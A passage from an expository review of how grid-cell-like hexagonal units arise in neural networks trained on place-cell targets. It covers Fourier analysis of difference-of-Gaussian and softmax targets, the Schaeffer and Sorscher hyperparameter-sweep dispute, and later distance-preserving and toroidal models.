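When the targets have a surround, the ring is larger and passes close to many grid points in many directions. Training then produces a more or less arbitrary mixture. This is the irregular case, in which a hexagon occasionally appears by chance.

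### Why nonnegativity selects three waves

The cost s(g) breaks the tie among the mixtures. For small activities, Sorscher and colleagues approximate it by a polynomial:

s(g) ≈ s₀ + s₁g + s₂g² + s₃g³

The constant s₀ is the same for every map. The term s₁g affects only the map's average level, and s₂g² adds up to the same total for every map because the total squared activity is fixed. The cubic term is therefore the first that can distinguish one pattern from another. It penalizes maps with high peaks and shallow troughs less than maps with deep troughs.

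Cubing a sum of waves gives products of three waves, each of which averages to zero across the arena unless the three frequency vectors, taken with suitable signs, sum to zero. Three vectors of equal length sum to zero only if they point 120 degrees apart. The usual formula for a grid cell has vectors 60 degrees apart, but it describes the same three waves, because reversing a vector leaves its cosine wave unchanged. The phases must also agree, so that all three waves peak together.

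The following table compares four maps, each scaled to a mean squared activity of 1. The last two columns concern a strict ban on negative activity.

| Map | Deepest trough | Average of g³ | Share in ring waves after adding a constant | Share in ring waves after cutting off negative parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wave (stripes) | −1.41 | 0 | 33% | 50% |
| Two waves at right angles (square) | −2.00 | 0 | 20% | 50% |
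| Three waves 120° apart (hexagonal) | −1.22 | 0.82 | 40% | 64% |
| The hexagonal map with signs reversed | −2.45 | −0.82 | 14% | 36% |

The cubic-term argument strictly covers only a weak penalty on negative activity, but a ReLU, which rules out negative activity completely, leads to the same pattern. A map made only of ring waves is negative in places, so a nonnegative unit has to add other components. If the targets have power only on the ring, these components use up part of the activity budget without helping to reconstruct the targets. The best map therefore keeps the largest possible share of its squared activity in ring waves.

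The simplest fix is to add a constant that lifts the deepest trough to zero. The sum of three unscaled cosine waves has a mean square of 1.5 and a minimum of −1.5. Adding a constant of 1.5 adds 2.25 to the mean square, so the ring waves account for 1.5 out of 3.75, or 40 per cent. Setting the negative values to zero instead keeps a larger share in the ring waves. That share equals the fraction of the original map's squared activity that came from positive values. Stripe and square maps are symmetric about zero, so they keep exactly half. The hexagonal map keeps 64 per cent because it has tall peaks and shallow troughs.

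Dordek and colleagues had reached the same conclusion in a different way. Using a scale on which these percentages are halved, they proved that no striped or square map could score above 0.25. They found a hexagonal map that scored 0.2558, but did not claim it was the best possible. If the negative parts are cut off exactly, the score is about 0.32.

Reversing the sign of a hexagonal map turns the peaks at its lattice points into holes. Without the nonnegativity constraint, the reversed map works as well as the original because the output weights can change sign. This symmetry holds with a tanh but not with a ReLU. Sorscher and colleagues point out that many other nonlinearities would also break it, so nonnegativity is sufficient but not necessary.

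### From one unit to a population

With several hidden units and no constraint on their signs, the best solution uses the waves with the highest eigenvalues, but any rotation of those waves among the units works equally well. For a fixed activity budget, the targets therefore determine the population's geometry but not the tuning of individual units. Requiring the units' activity to be nonnegative removes much of the remaining freedom in their tuning. In this theory, agreement between networks in unit tuning requires both the targets and the nonlinearity.

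The prediction weakens as the number of units grows. A thin ring contains too few waves for a large population, so the population also uses frequencies on either side of the ring. In this thicker band, three frequencies can add up to zero without forming an equilateral triangle. In simulations, Sorscher and colleagues still found that a significant fraction of the maps were hexagonal.

The theory does not give a convincing account of grid modules either. Dordek and colleagues trained a chain of output units in which each unit learned from what the earlier ones had left unexplained. The spacings of the hexagonal maps fell into two clusters with a ratio of about 1.4, close to the mean ratio between modules in rats, but rats have more than two modules. Sorscher and colleagues traced similar ratios in their own simulations to the shape of the arena. In a square arena with joined edges, the shortest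 possible frequency vectors have lengths in the proportions 1, √2 and 2, so a ratio of 1.4 appears regardless of what the network does. They cautioned that the arena's shape probably does not explain the modules in the brain.

### A calculation with two kinds of surround

The theory makes numerical predictions, which depend strongly on how one scales the two Gaussians. Take a centre 0.12 m wide, a surround 0.24 m wide and an arena 2.2 m across. If the heights of the Gaussians are a₁ and a₂ and their widths are σ₁ and σ₂, the two-dimensional Fourier transform of the profile is

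p̂(k) = 2π[a₁σ₁² exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − a₂σ₂² exp(−σ₂²k²/2)]

and the power is the square of this. At zero frequency the exponentials equal 1, and the transform is simply the total volume of the centre minus that of the surround.

Normalising each Gaussian to a total of 1 makes the centre four times as high as the surround. The volumes then cancel, and the power at zero frequency is exactly zero. Setting the derivative to zero gives the ring:

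k² = 2 ln(σ₂²/σ₁²) / (σ₂² − σ₁²) = 2 ln 4 / 0.0432 = 64.2

so k is 8.01 radians per metre. The waves repeat every 0.78 m. The spacing of a hexagonal lattice is 2/√3 times the wavelength of its waves, which gives 0.91 m. An arena of this size has room for only about seven firing fields.

The DoS target is close to this case, because away from the walls the sum that normalises each Gaussian is proportional to that Gaussian's volume. With 512 place cells in the arena, the sum is about 9.6 for the centre and 38 for the surround, which again makes the centre four times as high as the surround.

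If both Gaussians have the same height, the surround has four times the volume of the centre, and the total is strongly negative. A ring still appears at 11.3 radians per metre, but it is very weak compared with the component at zero frequency.

| Frequency (radians per metre) | Power, each Gaussian normalised | Power, equal heights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant map) | 0 | 102 |
| 2.86 (slowest wave that fits the arena) | 0.10 | 56 |
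| 8.01 | 1 | 0 |
| 11.33 | 0.62 | 1 |

Each column gives power relative to its own ring. With equal heights, the constant map has about 100 times the power of the ring, and the slowest waves have more than 50 times. The frequency that is strongest for the normalised target has no power. The theory therefore predicts no hexagonal lattice for the equal-height target, even with ReLU units.

Schaeffer and colleagues noticed that several papers reporting hexagonal units described a DoG target with equal heights, while their code used the DoS target. Anyone repeating the experiments from those descriptions would therefore use a different target from the one in the code. The 2023 paper by Sorscher and colleagues does give the softmax formula.

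For these two widths, the ring has more power than the constant map only if the centre is between about 2.8 and 16 times as high as the surround. Schaeffer and colleagues also require the ring's frequency to exceed 2π divided by the width of the arena, so that at least one full wave fits inside. That lowers the upper limit to about 13. The workable range in their own analysis also spanned less than a factor of ten. However, their published formula for the peak uses the one-dimensional Fourier transform, which multiplies each Gaussian by σ instead of σ². With the normalised heights used here, the formula would give a ring at 5.7 radians per metre and a lattice spacing of 1.28 m, which is about 40 per cent too large for a two-dimensional arena.

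With the same numbers, no pattern has a large advantage. With joined edges, the possible frequencies are whole-number steps of 2.86 radians per metre along each wall, and the ring has a radius of 2.8 steps. Eight waves each have at least about 95 per cent of the peak power. Two of them run along the diagonals and would form a square lattice, but they are at most a few per cent stronger than the others, which helps to explain the irregular maps. Three of the eight, with step counts of (3, 1), (−2, 2) and (−1, −3), add up to zero and are separated by angles of 117, 117 and 127 degrees. Nonnegativity would favour this triple, which would form a slightly distorted hexagonal lattice.

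If we widen both Gaussians by the same factor, the lattice spacing grows by that factor too. For a surround twice as wide as the centre, the predicted spacing is 7.55 times the width of the centre. When Dordek and colleagues varied the width of their place cells, the spacing grew by about 7.5 units for each unit of width. This match is good evidence for the theory in the one-layer network. It also means the experimenter sets the spacing by choosing the width of the place cells.

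### Hexagons without movement

The derivation needs only the correlation matrix of the targets, a limit on activity and a nonlinearity that treats positive and negative activity differently. It doesn't involve velocity, memory or time, so it applies equally to a feedforward network such as Dordek's, which has no memory and receives no velocity input. Sorscher and colleagues accept this and describe Dordek's model as a counterexample to the idea that the existence of grid cells by itself implies path integration.

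They think the different architectures produce the same maps because they contain "a common position encoding sub-problem". They regard this as a strength of the theory, since one explanation covers several models that had seemed unrelated. They also expect the same patterns for other continuous quantities, such as the pitch and volume of a sound. But the experimenters gave all three networks the same place cells, and when they changed the profile of those cells, the maps in all three changed together. If the theory is right, the agreement among the networks comes from that shared choice and from nonnegativity, and is not evidence that the task of keeping track of position produces the maps.

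The theory's relevance to the brain depends largely on whether the centre-surround target is realistic. Schaeffer and colleagues object that real place cells have no inhibitory surround, that their fields vary in size, and that the fields cluster around landmarks and rewards instead of covering the room evenly. Uneven coverage breaks the assumption that similarity depends only on displacement, and without that assumption the eigenvectors need not be waves. Sorscher and colleagues interpret the surround as grid-like cells exciting the place cells nearest to the animal's position and inhibiting their neighbours. They add that any stable spatial responses with the same correlations could serve as targets in place of place cells. This makes the theory more general, but the brain must still have a signal with those correlations. Dorrell and Whittington see no evidence so far for the link between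 place cells and grid cells that the theory requires.

A separate question is whether trained recurrent networks find the maps that the theory identifies as best. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022, *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*) and Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023, *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*) debated this question.

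Path integration does seem to align the lattices, an effect that the theory leaves out. The lattices of a real module share one orientation, but Dorrell and Whittington report that in models that only encode position, they fall into two groups rotated by 30 degrees relative to each other. Two orientations work just as well for reconstructing place cells, because every direction on the ring is equally good, but they prevent the simple update rule that shifted copies make possible. The lattices do line up in recurrent networks trained to path-integrate with the same kind of target.

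## How often do networks that solve the task develop hexagonal units?

Pattern-formation theory identifies the best map for a given target, but training is not guaranteed to find it. In 2019, Sorscher and colleagues asked why networks with different architectures "all converge to a grid-like solution". Schaeffer and colleagues quoted this question and tested its premise by training thousands of recurrent networks to path-integrate and checking each one for grid-like units. Most of the networks learned the task, but few of them developed units resembling grid cells.

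### What the sweep varied

Schaeffer and colleagues ran a hyperparameter sweep, training the same kind of network many times under different settings. The first version of their paper, from August 2022, covered more than 5,500 networks, and the version they presented at the NeurIPS conference later that year covered more than 11,000.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Architecture | simple recurrent network, LSTM, and two other gated designs (GRU and UGRNN) |
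| Nonlinearity | sigmoid, tanh, ReLU, or none |
| Optimiser (the rule for changing the weights) | SGD, Adam, RMSProp |
| Target code | Cartesian coordinates, polar coordinates, Gaussian, DoG, DoS |
| Loss | squared error, distance in polar coordinates, or cross-entropy for place-cell targets |
| Other settings | dropout, starting weights, penalty on large weights, seed |

For the place-cell targets, they also varied the field width, the width of the surround relative to the centre, the number of fields per simulated cell, and whether all cells had the same field width. For DoG targets, the conference version also varied the relative heights of the two Gaussians.

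A network passed the path-integration test if its average position error was below 10 cm, a limit that allows for noise in the decoding algorithm. This limit is demanding, since always guessing the centre of the 2.2 m wide room would give an average error of about 84 cm. But the walks in the main sweeps lasted only 20 time steps. Longer walks would give errors more time to build up, which might increase the advantage of a code that is easy to update.

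The test for grid cells was lenient, because a network counted as possibly having them if even one hidden unit had a grid score above the threshold. The main comparison used a threshold of 0.8, well above the 0.37 that Banino and colleagues had used, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that many units with lower scores looked nothing like grid cells. Some units with scores as high as 1.3 also looked nothing like grid cells.

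The one-unit rule makes grid cells look more common than they are. A typical network in the sweep had 1,024 hidden units. If each smooth map without a lattice had a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the threshold, and the units' scores were independent, about 64 per cent of networks without any lattice would still have at least one passing unit. A low pass rate under this rule can therefore show that grid cells are rare, but a network that passes may not have any.

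Trying every combination of settings would have taken too much computing power, so Schaeffer and colleagues concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grid cells in earlier papers. This biased the search in favour of grid cells, which strengthens the negative result. It also means that the share of networks with grid-like units in their search is not the share among all possible networks, or even among all those that researchers might reasonably build.

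The overall share of networks that develop grid-like units depends heavily on how many runs use each target code, so comparing target codes is much more informative than any overall percentage. The settings listed for the main DoS sweep allow 7,680 combinations, while those for the main Gaussian sweep allow 1,024. Suppose that 40 per cent of DoS networks developed grid-like units and no other networks did. The overall rate would be 4 per cent if a tenth of the runs used DoS targets, and 28 per cent if seven tenths did.

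### Results for each target code

Networks trained on Cartesian or polar coordinates did not develop grid cells. For Cartesian coordinates, the theory gives no reason to expect them, because the correlation matrix of the targets has only two eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues. In a room centred on the origin, these are ramps, one rising from west to east and the other from south to north. A network could produce the output from just two units with those maps.

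The sweep's results are consistent with Cueva and Wei's finding of lattices in networks trained with Cartesian targets. Those networks needed a penalty on high activity, which is not among the sweep's listed settings, and their mostly rectangular lattices would have failed a test for sixfold symmetry.

Gaussian targets did not produce grid cells either. Some units in these networks had high grid scores, but their maps had triangular symmetry without a repeating pattern. The score is known to be high for some maps of this kind. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested the design of Banino and colleagues, which combines Gaussian targets with 50 per cent dropout. When they removed the dropout, they found neither square nor hexagonal lattices, consistent with what Banino and colleagues had reported.

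Some networks trained with DoS targets developed hexagonal lattices, but they were no better at path integration. In their 2023 response to Sorscher and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues stress that the DoS target does not reduce position error, so a researcher interested only in accurate navigation would have no reason to prefer it.

Later modelling supports the view that the task alone is not enough to produce grid cells. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* describes a network that path-integrates without them. It concludes that other spatial cells may also be able to support path integration, and that learning grid cells requires additional tasks or constraints. It also notes that this does not rule out a role for grid cells in path integration. A network that works without grid cells shows only that they are not necessary for the task as the experimenter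 posed it.

### One run in 1,086

The published target was a difference of Gaussians (DoG) of equal height, but the code used a difference of softmaxes (DoS). To test whether this mattered, Schaeffer and colleagues trained ReLU networks on the published target, varying the width of the centre and the relative width of the surround. None of the networks developed grids, as the Fourier calculation predicts.

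In a harder test, Schaeffer and colleagues kept the two widths at values known to work with DoS targets and varied the ratio of the centre's height to the surround's, including a range for which the theory predicts a lattice. Outside that range, no lattices appeared, as predicted. Inside it, most networks had grid scores no better than those of filtered noise with its negative values set to zero, and well below those of DoS networks.

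They then searched the promising range more densely, using heights close to those the DoS formula produces. One of the 1,086 runs had grid scores above the DoS distribution. That run used seed 1 and a centre about 3.57 times as high as its surround. The two runs with the same settings but seeds 0 and 2 had poor scores. A researcher who tried only seed 1 could therefore have published a successful DoG model that a colleague using seed 0 would have failed to reproduce.

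One of the 1,086 runs with DoG targets matched or beat the scores of networks with a well-chosen DoS target. That criterion is much stricter than having a single unit score above 0.8, so the figure does not measure how often grid cells appear under DoG targets. Most of the other runs were hard to distinguish from noise, which is more informative.

The DoS target works much better than a DoG target with nearly the same heights, although the theory treats the two as almost equivalent away from the walls. Schaeffer and colleagues describe this advantage as a boost that the theory does not capture. One possible reason is that the simulated place cells lie at random positions, so some parts of the room have more of them than others. With 512 cells and centres 12 cm wide, the summed activity of the Gaussian centres varies from place to place with a standard deviation of about 23 per cent of its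 mean. The softmax divides out both this variation and the drop in the sum near the walls. A DoG target with fixed heights keeps both, so its correlations depend on location as well as displacement, whereas the theory assumes they depend on displacement alone. Training DoG networks with evenly spaced place cells would test this explanation.

The loss function may also matter. The theory assumes squared error, but the networks with place-cell targets minimised cross-entropy, which compares the output and the target as probability distributions over the place cells. A pattern that minimises squared error may not minimise cross-entropy, and even if it does, training may not reach it.

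### Spacing, modules and more varied place cells

Schaeffer and colleagues studied the lattices using DoS targets, which were the most likely to produce them. They trained three networks for each width of the place-cell fields. The lattice spacing rose steadily with the width, as the theory predicts, so these networks provide no independent prediction of spacing in the brain.

In almost every run, the spacings formed a single cluster, so the network had at most one module, whereas a rat has several. This result is not in dispute. Sorscher and colleagues had acknowledged the lack of multiple modules in 2019, and another group reported the same result at about the time of the sweep.

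Schaeffer and colleagues also asked whether separate networks with different target widths could serve as separate modules. The ratios between neighbouring spacings were closer to 1 than to the 1.4 found in animals. This comparison adds little, because the ratio depends on how far apart the chosen widths are. If spacing is proportional to width, the ratio is 1.08 for widths of 12 cm and 13 cm, and 1.42 for widths of 12 cm and 17 cm.

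Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues made the target place cells vary more, as real ones do. They took the DoS settings that had worked best and gave each cell four fields on average, with widths drawn at random between 6 cm and 1 m and surrounds between 1.25 and 4.5 times as wide as the centre. The networks tracked position as accurately as before but developed no grid cells.

The result fits the theory, but the change was drastic. For a surround twice as wide as the centre, any field wider than about 34 cm favours wavelengths longer than the room. About 70 per cent of widths drawn evenly between 6 cm and 1 m are above that limit. The rest favour many different frequencies, which smears out the ring that hexagonal patterns depend on. Adding more fields at random positions should do less harm, since on average it raises the power at every frequency by the same factor. If the theory is right,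 the mixture of widths was the main problem, and a narrower mixture might still give lattices. Any comparison with the brain depends on how much variation the hexagons can survive, because widths in the brain vary but may not cover this whole range.

### The reply

Sorscher and colleagues replied in November 2022 that the results agreed with their theory. They wrote that hexagonal grid cells "robustly emerge precisely when prior theory predicts they should" and do not appear when it predicts they should not.

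This argument is serious because a sweep that includes Cartesian targets, plain Gaussians and equal-height differences of Gaussians mostly measures how often the settings meet the conditions for a hexagonal pattern. Similarly, water freezes reliably under the right conditions, even though it is solid at few of the temperatures and pressures one might pick at random. The reliability of the hexagonal pattern can be judged only from networks that meet its conditions.

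In their reply, Sorscher and colleagues also challenged two of the empirical results. They showed that DoS networks kept their grid cells when the target width varied between 11 and 13 cm, and they released new code in which Gaussian targets produced lattices.

Each of the theory's predictions can be checked against the experiments in the 2022 paper and the 2023 response. The predictions for Gaussian targets are the ones Schaeffer and colleagues draw from the theory.

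| Target and nonlinearity | Prediction | Result in the sweeps |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-height DoG, ReLU | no lattice | no lattice |
| DoG with heights outside the workable range, ReLU | no lattice | no lattice |
| DoG with heights inside the range, ReLU | hexagonal | mostly no better than noise |
| Gaussian, tanh | square | no better than noise |
| Gaussian, ReLU | hexagonal | no better than noise |
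| DoS with a well-chosen width, ReLU | hexagonal | hexagonal and square in the same networks |

The theory's negative predictions, which make up half of the reply's claims, held. But outside the DoS target, meeting the theory's conditions rarely produced a lattice, so "robustly" is too strong. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that power on a ring of suitable size is necessary for grid cells but not sufficient, and they describe the theory as at best "occasionally suggestive" of what trained networks do. That seems too harsh, because the theory correctly predicts which targets will fail and how spacing changes with width.

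### Gaussian targets and dropout

Gaussian targets matter to the dispute because they are easier to defend biologically than targets with an inhibitory surround. If they reliably produced lattices, the range of targets that yield grid cells would also be much wider than the sweep suggests.

The new code did produce lattices from Gaussian targets, but they were square. Sorscher and colleagues released the code after the review of the sweep paper had ended, according to FieteLab's *Sorscher 2022 Reproduction*, the critics' code repository. The code relied on an outdated version of TensorFlow, so Fiete's group rewrote it before testing.

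The network resembled the design of Banino and colleagues rather than the simple recurrent network for which Sorscher and colleagues had reported hexagons. The lattices appeared in the separate layer with 50 per cent dropout. The reply itself called the network "a significantly more complex LSTM architecture" and pointed out the dropout.

Schaeffer and colleagues then varied the settings one at a time. When they reduced or removed dropout, the square lattices disappeared but the position error did not get worse. Replacing the Adam optimiser with SGD had the same effect. The lattices in this network therefore depended on settings that did not help it track position. They also appeared only outside the LSTM, the part of the network that tracked position.

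The evidence on the learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each training step, is less clear. According to the main text, lowering it removed the lattices without affecting path integration, but according to the plot's caption, a high rate improved path integration. The text gives 0.1 as an example of a high rate, but the plotted values range only from about 0.0001 to 0.001. The learning rate may therefore affect both the lattices and path integration, which would make it a poor example of a choice unrelated to the task.

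In a second experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues trained the earlier, simpler kind of network on Gaussian targets with widths from 5 to 50 cm in steps of 2.5 cm, using both ReLU and tanh. They compared the scores with those of filtered noise at many levels of smoothness and of ReLU networks trained on a 12 cm DoS target. The Gaussian networks scored lower than almost all the noise maps, both on the hexagonal score for ReLU networks and on the square score for tanh networks. The DoS networks scored higher than most of the noise, particularly among the best units, which shows that the measures could detect lattices.

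Schaeffer and colleagues also cite independent work by Xu and colleagues, who obtained lattices from Gaussian targets only after adding another term to the loss. Together, these results are strong evidence that Gaussian targets do not produce lattices on their own. Even if the new code is a fair example, it produces square lattices, so it does not show how hexagonal grid cells could arise from Gaussian place cells.

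### Target width and square lattices

The two groups also disagreed about how precisely the width of a DoS target has to be set. In the 2022 sweep, which covered widths from 8 to 20 cm, modest changes could make the grid cells disappear. The reply covered only 11 to 13 cm and reported little change. The only other published difference was that the sweep used 1,024 hidden units and the reply used 4,096. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated their sweep with 4,096 units, grid cells still depended strongly on the width.

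Both observations can be correct, because a result can hold over a narrow range and fail over a wider one. What the failures mean for the theory depends on where they occur. The theory's ratio of 7.55 between lattice spacing and centre width gives the following values for a room 2.2 m across.

| Width of the centre | Predicted spacing | Firing fields that fit in the room |
|---|---|---|
| 8 cm | 60 cm | about 15 |
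| 11 cm | 83 cm | about 8 |
| 13 cm | 98 cm | about 6 |
| 20 cm | 151 cm | 2 or 3 |

At 20 cm, the room is too small to show a lattice, so a low grid score there is little evidence against the theory. At 8 cm, the room has space for about 15 fields and the theory predicts a clear hexagonal pattern, so a lack of grid cells there would count against the theory.

The reply's range of place-cell widths, 11 to 13 cm, is also too narrow to cover two neighbouring grid modules. Across that range the grid spacing changes by a factor of 1.18, but neighbouring modules in an animal differ by a factor of about 1.42. For the rat with modules at 61 and 85 cm, the theory would require place-cell widths of about 8 and 11 cm, and a model of that animal's grid cells would have to work at both.

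Another result conflicts with the theory's account of nonnegativity. According to Sorscher and colleagues, replacing tanh with ReLU should make networks favour hexagonal lattices over square ones. Schaeffer and colleagues made this change in networks with the recommended DoS target, using three seeds for each nonlinearity. Hexagonal scores rose, as Sorscher and colleagues had also found, but square scores rose more. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at the maps of units with high square scores and confirmed that they had square lattices.

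Too little training is unlikely to be the explanation, since these networks trained for 20 times as long as those of Sorscher and colleagues. The shape of the room does not seem to explain it either. A square map keeps a smaller share of its activity in the useful waves, and the waves that form a square would need over a quarter more power to make up for this. At a width of 12 cm, the diagonal waves in this room are at most a few per cent stronger than the others.

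However, that calculation concerns the best map for a single unit. A network with thousands of units has to divide many waves among them, and gradual changes to the weights may leave some units with a good pattern that is not the best one. The result shows that a ReLU does not reliably select hexagons in a whole population, but the theory could still be correct about the single best map.

### Whether fine-tuning is a fair objection

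Sorscher and colleagues read the 2022 paper as an accusation that earlier work involved "non-transparent fine-tuning". Schaeffer and colleagues responded that the paper "is not about fine-tuning". They say their objection is that researchers chose an improbable target because it gives grid cells, then presented the grid cells as a natural result of path integration. But the 2022 paper did list sensitivity to settings and seeds among its main findings, so Sorscher and colleagues had some reason to read it that way.

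The complaint about presentation is partly justified. One of the highlights of the 2023 paper by Sorscher and colleagues reads "RNNs trained to path integrate with nonnegative firing develop hexagonal grid cells". The sweep refutes this claim as worded, because many of its networks fit the description but have no grid cells. The highlight leaves out the condition on the target code. The short summary on the same page does mention centre-surround structure alongside nonnegative firing, so the paper did not conceal the condition, but someone who read only the highlights would miss it.

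The two sides are closer on this point than their language suggests. Researchers who hold that hexagons appear only under the theory's conditions also accept that path integration alone is not enough to produce them. *Hexagons all the way down*, which studies grid cells as a distance-preserving map, treats the matter as settled, saying that the link between grid cells and path integration in the early trained networks "has been shown to be weak".

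Dorrell and Whittington distinguish between the two objections in their 2026 review. They call the need for fine-tuning interesting but "clearly not fatal", since the brain could use the required parameters. This is a good answer to the question of whether a model could describe the brain, because biological systems depend on many quantities that have to lie within a narrow range, and evolution and development have had ample opportunity to adjust them.

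An anonymous eLife reviewer of Dorrell and Whittington's paper took the objection further, arguing that some modellers try both to show what grid cells are for and to find the parameters that produce them. If modellers adjust the parameters until grid cells appear, the reviewer argued, the result is weak evidence of what grid cells are for, because other parameters would have given other solutions to the same task. Dorrell and Whittington replied that they had never found the dependence on parameters as damning as Schaeffer and colleagues did. They took it to mean only that the theory holds within a certain range, and said that modellers should run parameter sweeps and state how the results limit their claims.

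The reviewer's point and the reply to it are compatible. A model that works only in a narrow range can still describe the brain correctly, but the evidence for it must then be something other than the appearance of grid cells, such as measurements showing that the brain operates in that range. Schaeffer and colleagues also think it highly unlikely that anyone training such networks would have predicted grid cells before experimenters found them in rats, because the sweep produced them so rarely.

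The need for fine-tuning weakens a convergence claim more than it weakens a model of one brain. A brain needs only one set of parameters that works, but the convergence claim is that separate systems arrive at the same code because they face the same problem, without anyone coordinating their parameters. In the sweep, networks with different targets solved the same problem to within 10 cm, and most of them did so without a hexagonal lattice. This is direct evidence against convergence at the level of unit tuning. The networks could still share a geometry or a mechanism, since rate maps and grid scores describe only one unit at a time.

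Dorrell and Whittington consider the choice of target a more "existential threat" to this family of models. If the brain's place cells lack the surround that the theory needs, the right parameters would not solve the problem.

The theory's other assumption about place cells is that similarity depends only on displacement. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), by Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, examined this in 320 sessions of calcium imaging, which records the activity of many neurons at once through changes in fluorescence. For each session, they computed the matrix of correlations between positions, whose eigenvectors the theory uses. They concluded that real place cells are unlikely to satisfy the assumption.

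## Which constraints produce hexagonal units reliably?

The theory of pattern formation requires the network to be trained on place cells with an inhibitory surround, which nobody has observed in the hippocampus. Later models drop this training target and constrain the hidden representation directly, and most of them produce hexagonal units. The models differ in whether their lattices share an orientation and whether they form several modules. Few modellers have tested how often the hexagons appear.

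### Codes that preserve distance

A code is conformal if a short step changes the population's activity by an amount that depends only on the length of the step, and not on its direction or starting point:

‖g(x + Δx) − g(x)‖ ≈ s‖Δx‖

A repeating code can keep changes in activity proportional to the distance moved only over short distances. Take two units on a straight track with activities cos(kx) and sin(kx), which repeat every 60 cm. A step of 5 cm changes their joint activity by about 1 per cent less than proportionality requires. The shortfall is 10 per cent for a step of 15 cm and 36 per cent for 30 cm, and a step of 60 cm leaves the joint activity unchanged.

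Pettersen, Schøyen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Grid Cells Without Path Integration*, turned this property into a loss. With d for the distance between positions x and x′, it is

L = α · mean[exp(−d²/2σ²) · (d − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖)²] − (1 − α) · mean[Σᵢ gᵢ(x)]

where every activity is nonnegative and g(x) always has length 1. The first term penalizes mismatches between physical and neural distance, mainly for positions within about σ of each other. The second rewards high total activity, which limits the capacity of the code because it pushes all the units to be active together. With 100 units, the total is 1 if one unit is active and 10 if all are equally active.

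This loss produces hexagonal maps even in a feedforward network that does no path integration. Dorrell and Whittington report that if σ is much larger than the room, the loss applies to long distances too, and with many neurons the best code consists of place cells. They also report that the hexagons disappear if an L2 penalty replaces the loss's second term, an L1 norm, and call this an interesting mathematical puzzle.

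They explain the hexagons by the same mechanism as in the earlier models. A slow wave hardly changes within the distance σ, so it cannot reproduce distances there, and a fast wave makes nearby positions too different. Intermediate frequencies work best, which again gives a ring of equally good waves, and the nonnegativity constraint can select three of them. On this account, the distance term replaces the inhibitory surround, and the modeller sets the lattice spacing through σ rather than through the width of the place cells. The lattices fall into two groups rotated 30 degrees from each other, as they do in the earlier models without path integration. When Pettersen and colleagues gave a recurrent network the same problem during path integration, the lattices aligned in a single module.

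Xu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization*, built distance preservation into the network instead of the loss. In their linear version, a matrix B(θ) that depends on the heading θ determines how the activity v changes, and the network rescales that change to a fixed length for each unit of distance travelled, Δr:

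v(x + Δx) = v(x) + s · [B(θ)v(x) / ‖B(θ)v(x)‖] · Δr

The loss has two terms:

L₀ = mean[(A(x, x′) − v(x)·u(x′))²]

L₁ = mean[‖v(x + Δx) − F(v(x), Δx)‖²]

L₀ makes the code reproduce Gaussian place cells A through nonnegative weights u. L₁ makes the update F produce the correct code for the new position. The average grid score was 0.86 in the linear network, where 82.5 per cent of units passed the 0.37 threshold of Banino and colleagues, and 0.87 in the nonlinear one, where 87.6 per cent passed. Without the rescaling, the maps were irregular or striped. Schaeffer and colleagues had found no hexagons with Gaussian targets in their sweeps, so the rescaling makes a difference here.

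However, preserving distance does not by itself favour hexagons over squares. Suppose a code contains a cosine and a sine for each of its waves, which all have wavenumber k. A short step of length r at an angle θ to a wave's direction changes that pair by about kr cos θ, and the squared changes add up across waves. A code with one wave is striped and does not preserve distance, because a step along the stripes changes nothing. Two waves at right angles form a square code and give k²r²(cos²θ + sin²θ) = k²r² in every direction. Three waves 60 degrees apart form a hexagonal code and give 1.5k²r² in every direction, so both codes preserve short distances.

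Xu, Gao and colleagues also argue that a hexagonal code reproduces the Gaussian targets better than a square one, because more waves of a hexagonal lattice fit below a given frequency limit. This is true if the frequency vectors of the two lattices have the same length, but the argument holds the lattice spacing fixed instead. At equal spacing, the hexagonal lattice has frequency vectors about 15 per cent longer, so about 15 per cent more waves of the square lattice fit below the limit and the argument would favour squares. *Hexagons all the way down* cannot settle the question either, because it applies a distance-preserving loss to cells that are hexagonal by definition.

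The modules in this network also come from its design, because Xu, Gao and colleagues divided the units into blocks before training and rescaled each block separately. The lattice spacings cluster around 0.47, 0.77 and 1.01. The paper gives the ratios between clusters as 1.37 and 1.31, although the first two means imply a ratio of 1.64.

### Why a torus is not enough

In *The Principle of Isomorphism*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) asked what the topology of a population's activity implies for the tuning of its units. They started from the fact that an animal can make two movements in either order and end up in the same place. If a network's updates share this property, its activity is bounded, and its two-dimensional code has no edges, then by a standard theorem the code must have the topology of a torus. The assumption about edges matters a great deal because place cells covering a closed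 room can also track position, and their activity forms a sheet with edges.

To study the link to single units, they built a feedforward network that converts each position into angles on two circles, which together make a torus, and passes these to 32 nonnegative units. The activity vector again has length 1. The loss is

L = mean[(‖Δg‖ − s‖Δx‖)² · exp(−‖Δx‖²/2σ²)] + λ(S − S₀)²

Here S = 1 − ‖mean of g‖² measures the size of the torus, and S₀ is the target size the experimenter chooses. S is close to zero when activity barely changes across the room, because the mean vector then has a length close to 1. S is larger when the activity vectors at different positions point in very different directions and partly cancel.

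Hexagons appeared reliably only at intermediate torus sizes. Small tori gave diffuse maps, and large ones gave maps closer to squares. Without the size term, the maps had uneven spacing and again tended towards squares. A network can therefore have a toroidal code, nonnegative units and a distance-preserving loss and still lack hexagonal units. The paper does not settle what makes the units hexagonal.

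Xu, Song and colleagues also replaced the size term with each of the two capacity penalties. The L2 penalty gave clear hexagons and the L1 penalty gave diffuse maps, the reverse of what Dorrell and Whittington report for the model of Pettersen and colleagues. Xu, Song and colleagues attribute their result to the size of the torus, arguing that a penalty works if its strength happens to put S in the right range. That could reconcile the two findings, but it would mean neither penalty is reliable without tuning. A recurrent version that path-integrates needed no size term. This suggests that path integration narrows the range of possible codes, although the evidence is example maps from individual units.

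### An update rule that works everywhere

Dorrell, Whittington and two colleagues took a different route in 2023, which Dorrell and Whittington summarise in their review. They required a single matrix to update the code correctly for a given step, wherever the animal is:

g(x + Δx) = W(Δx)g(x) for every x

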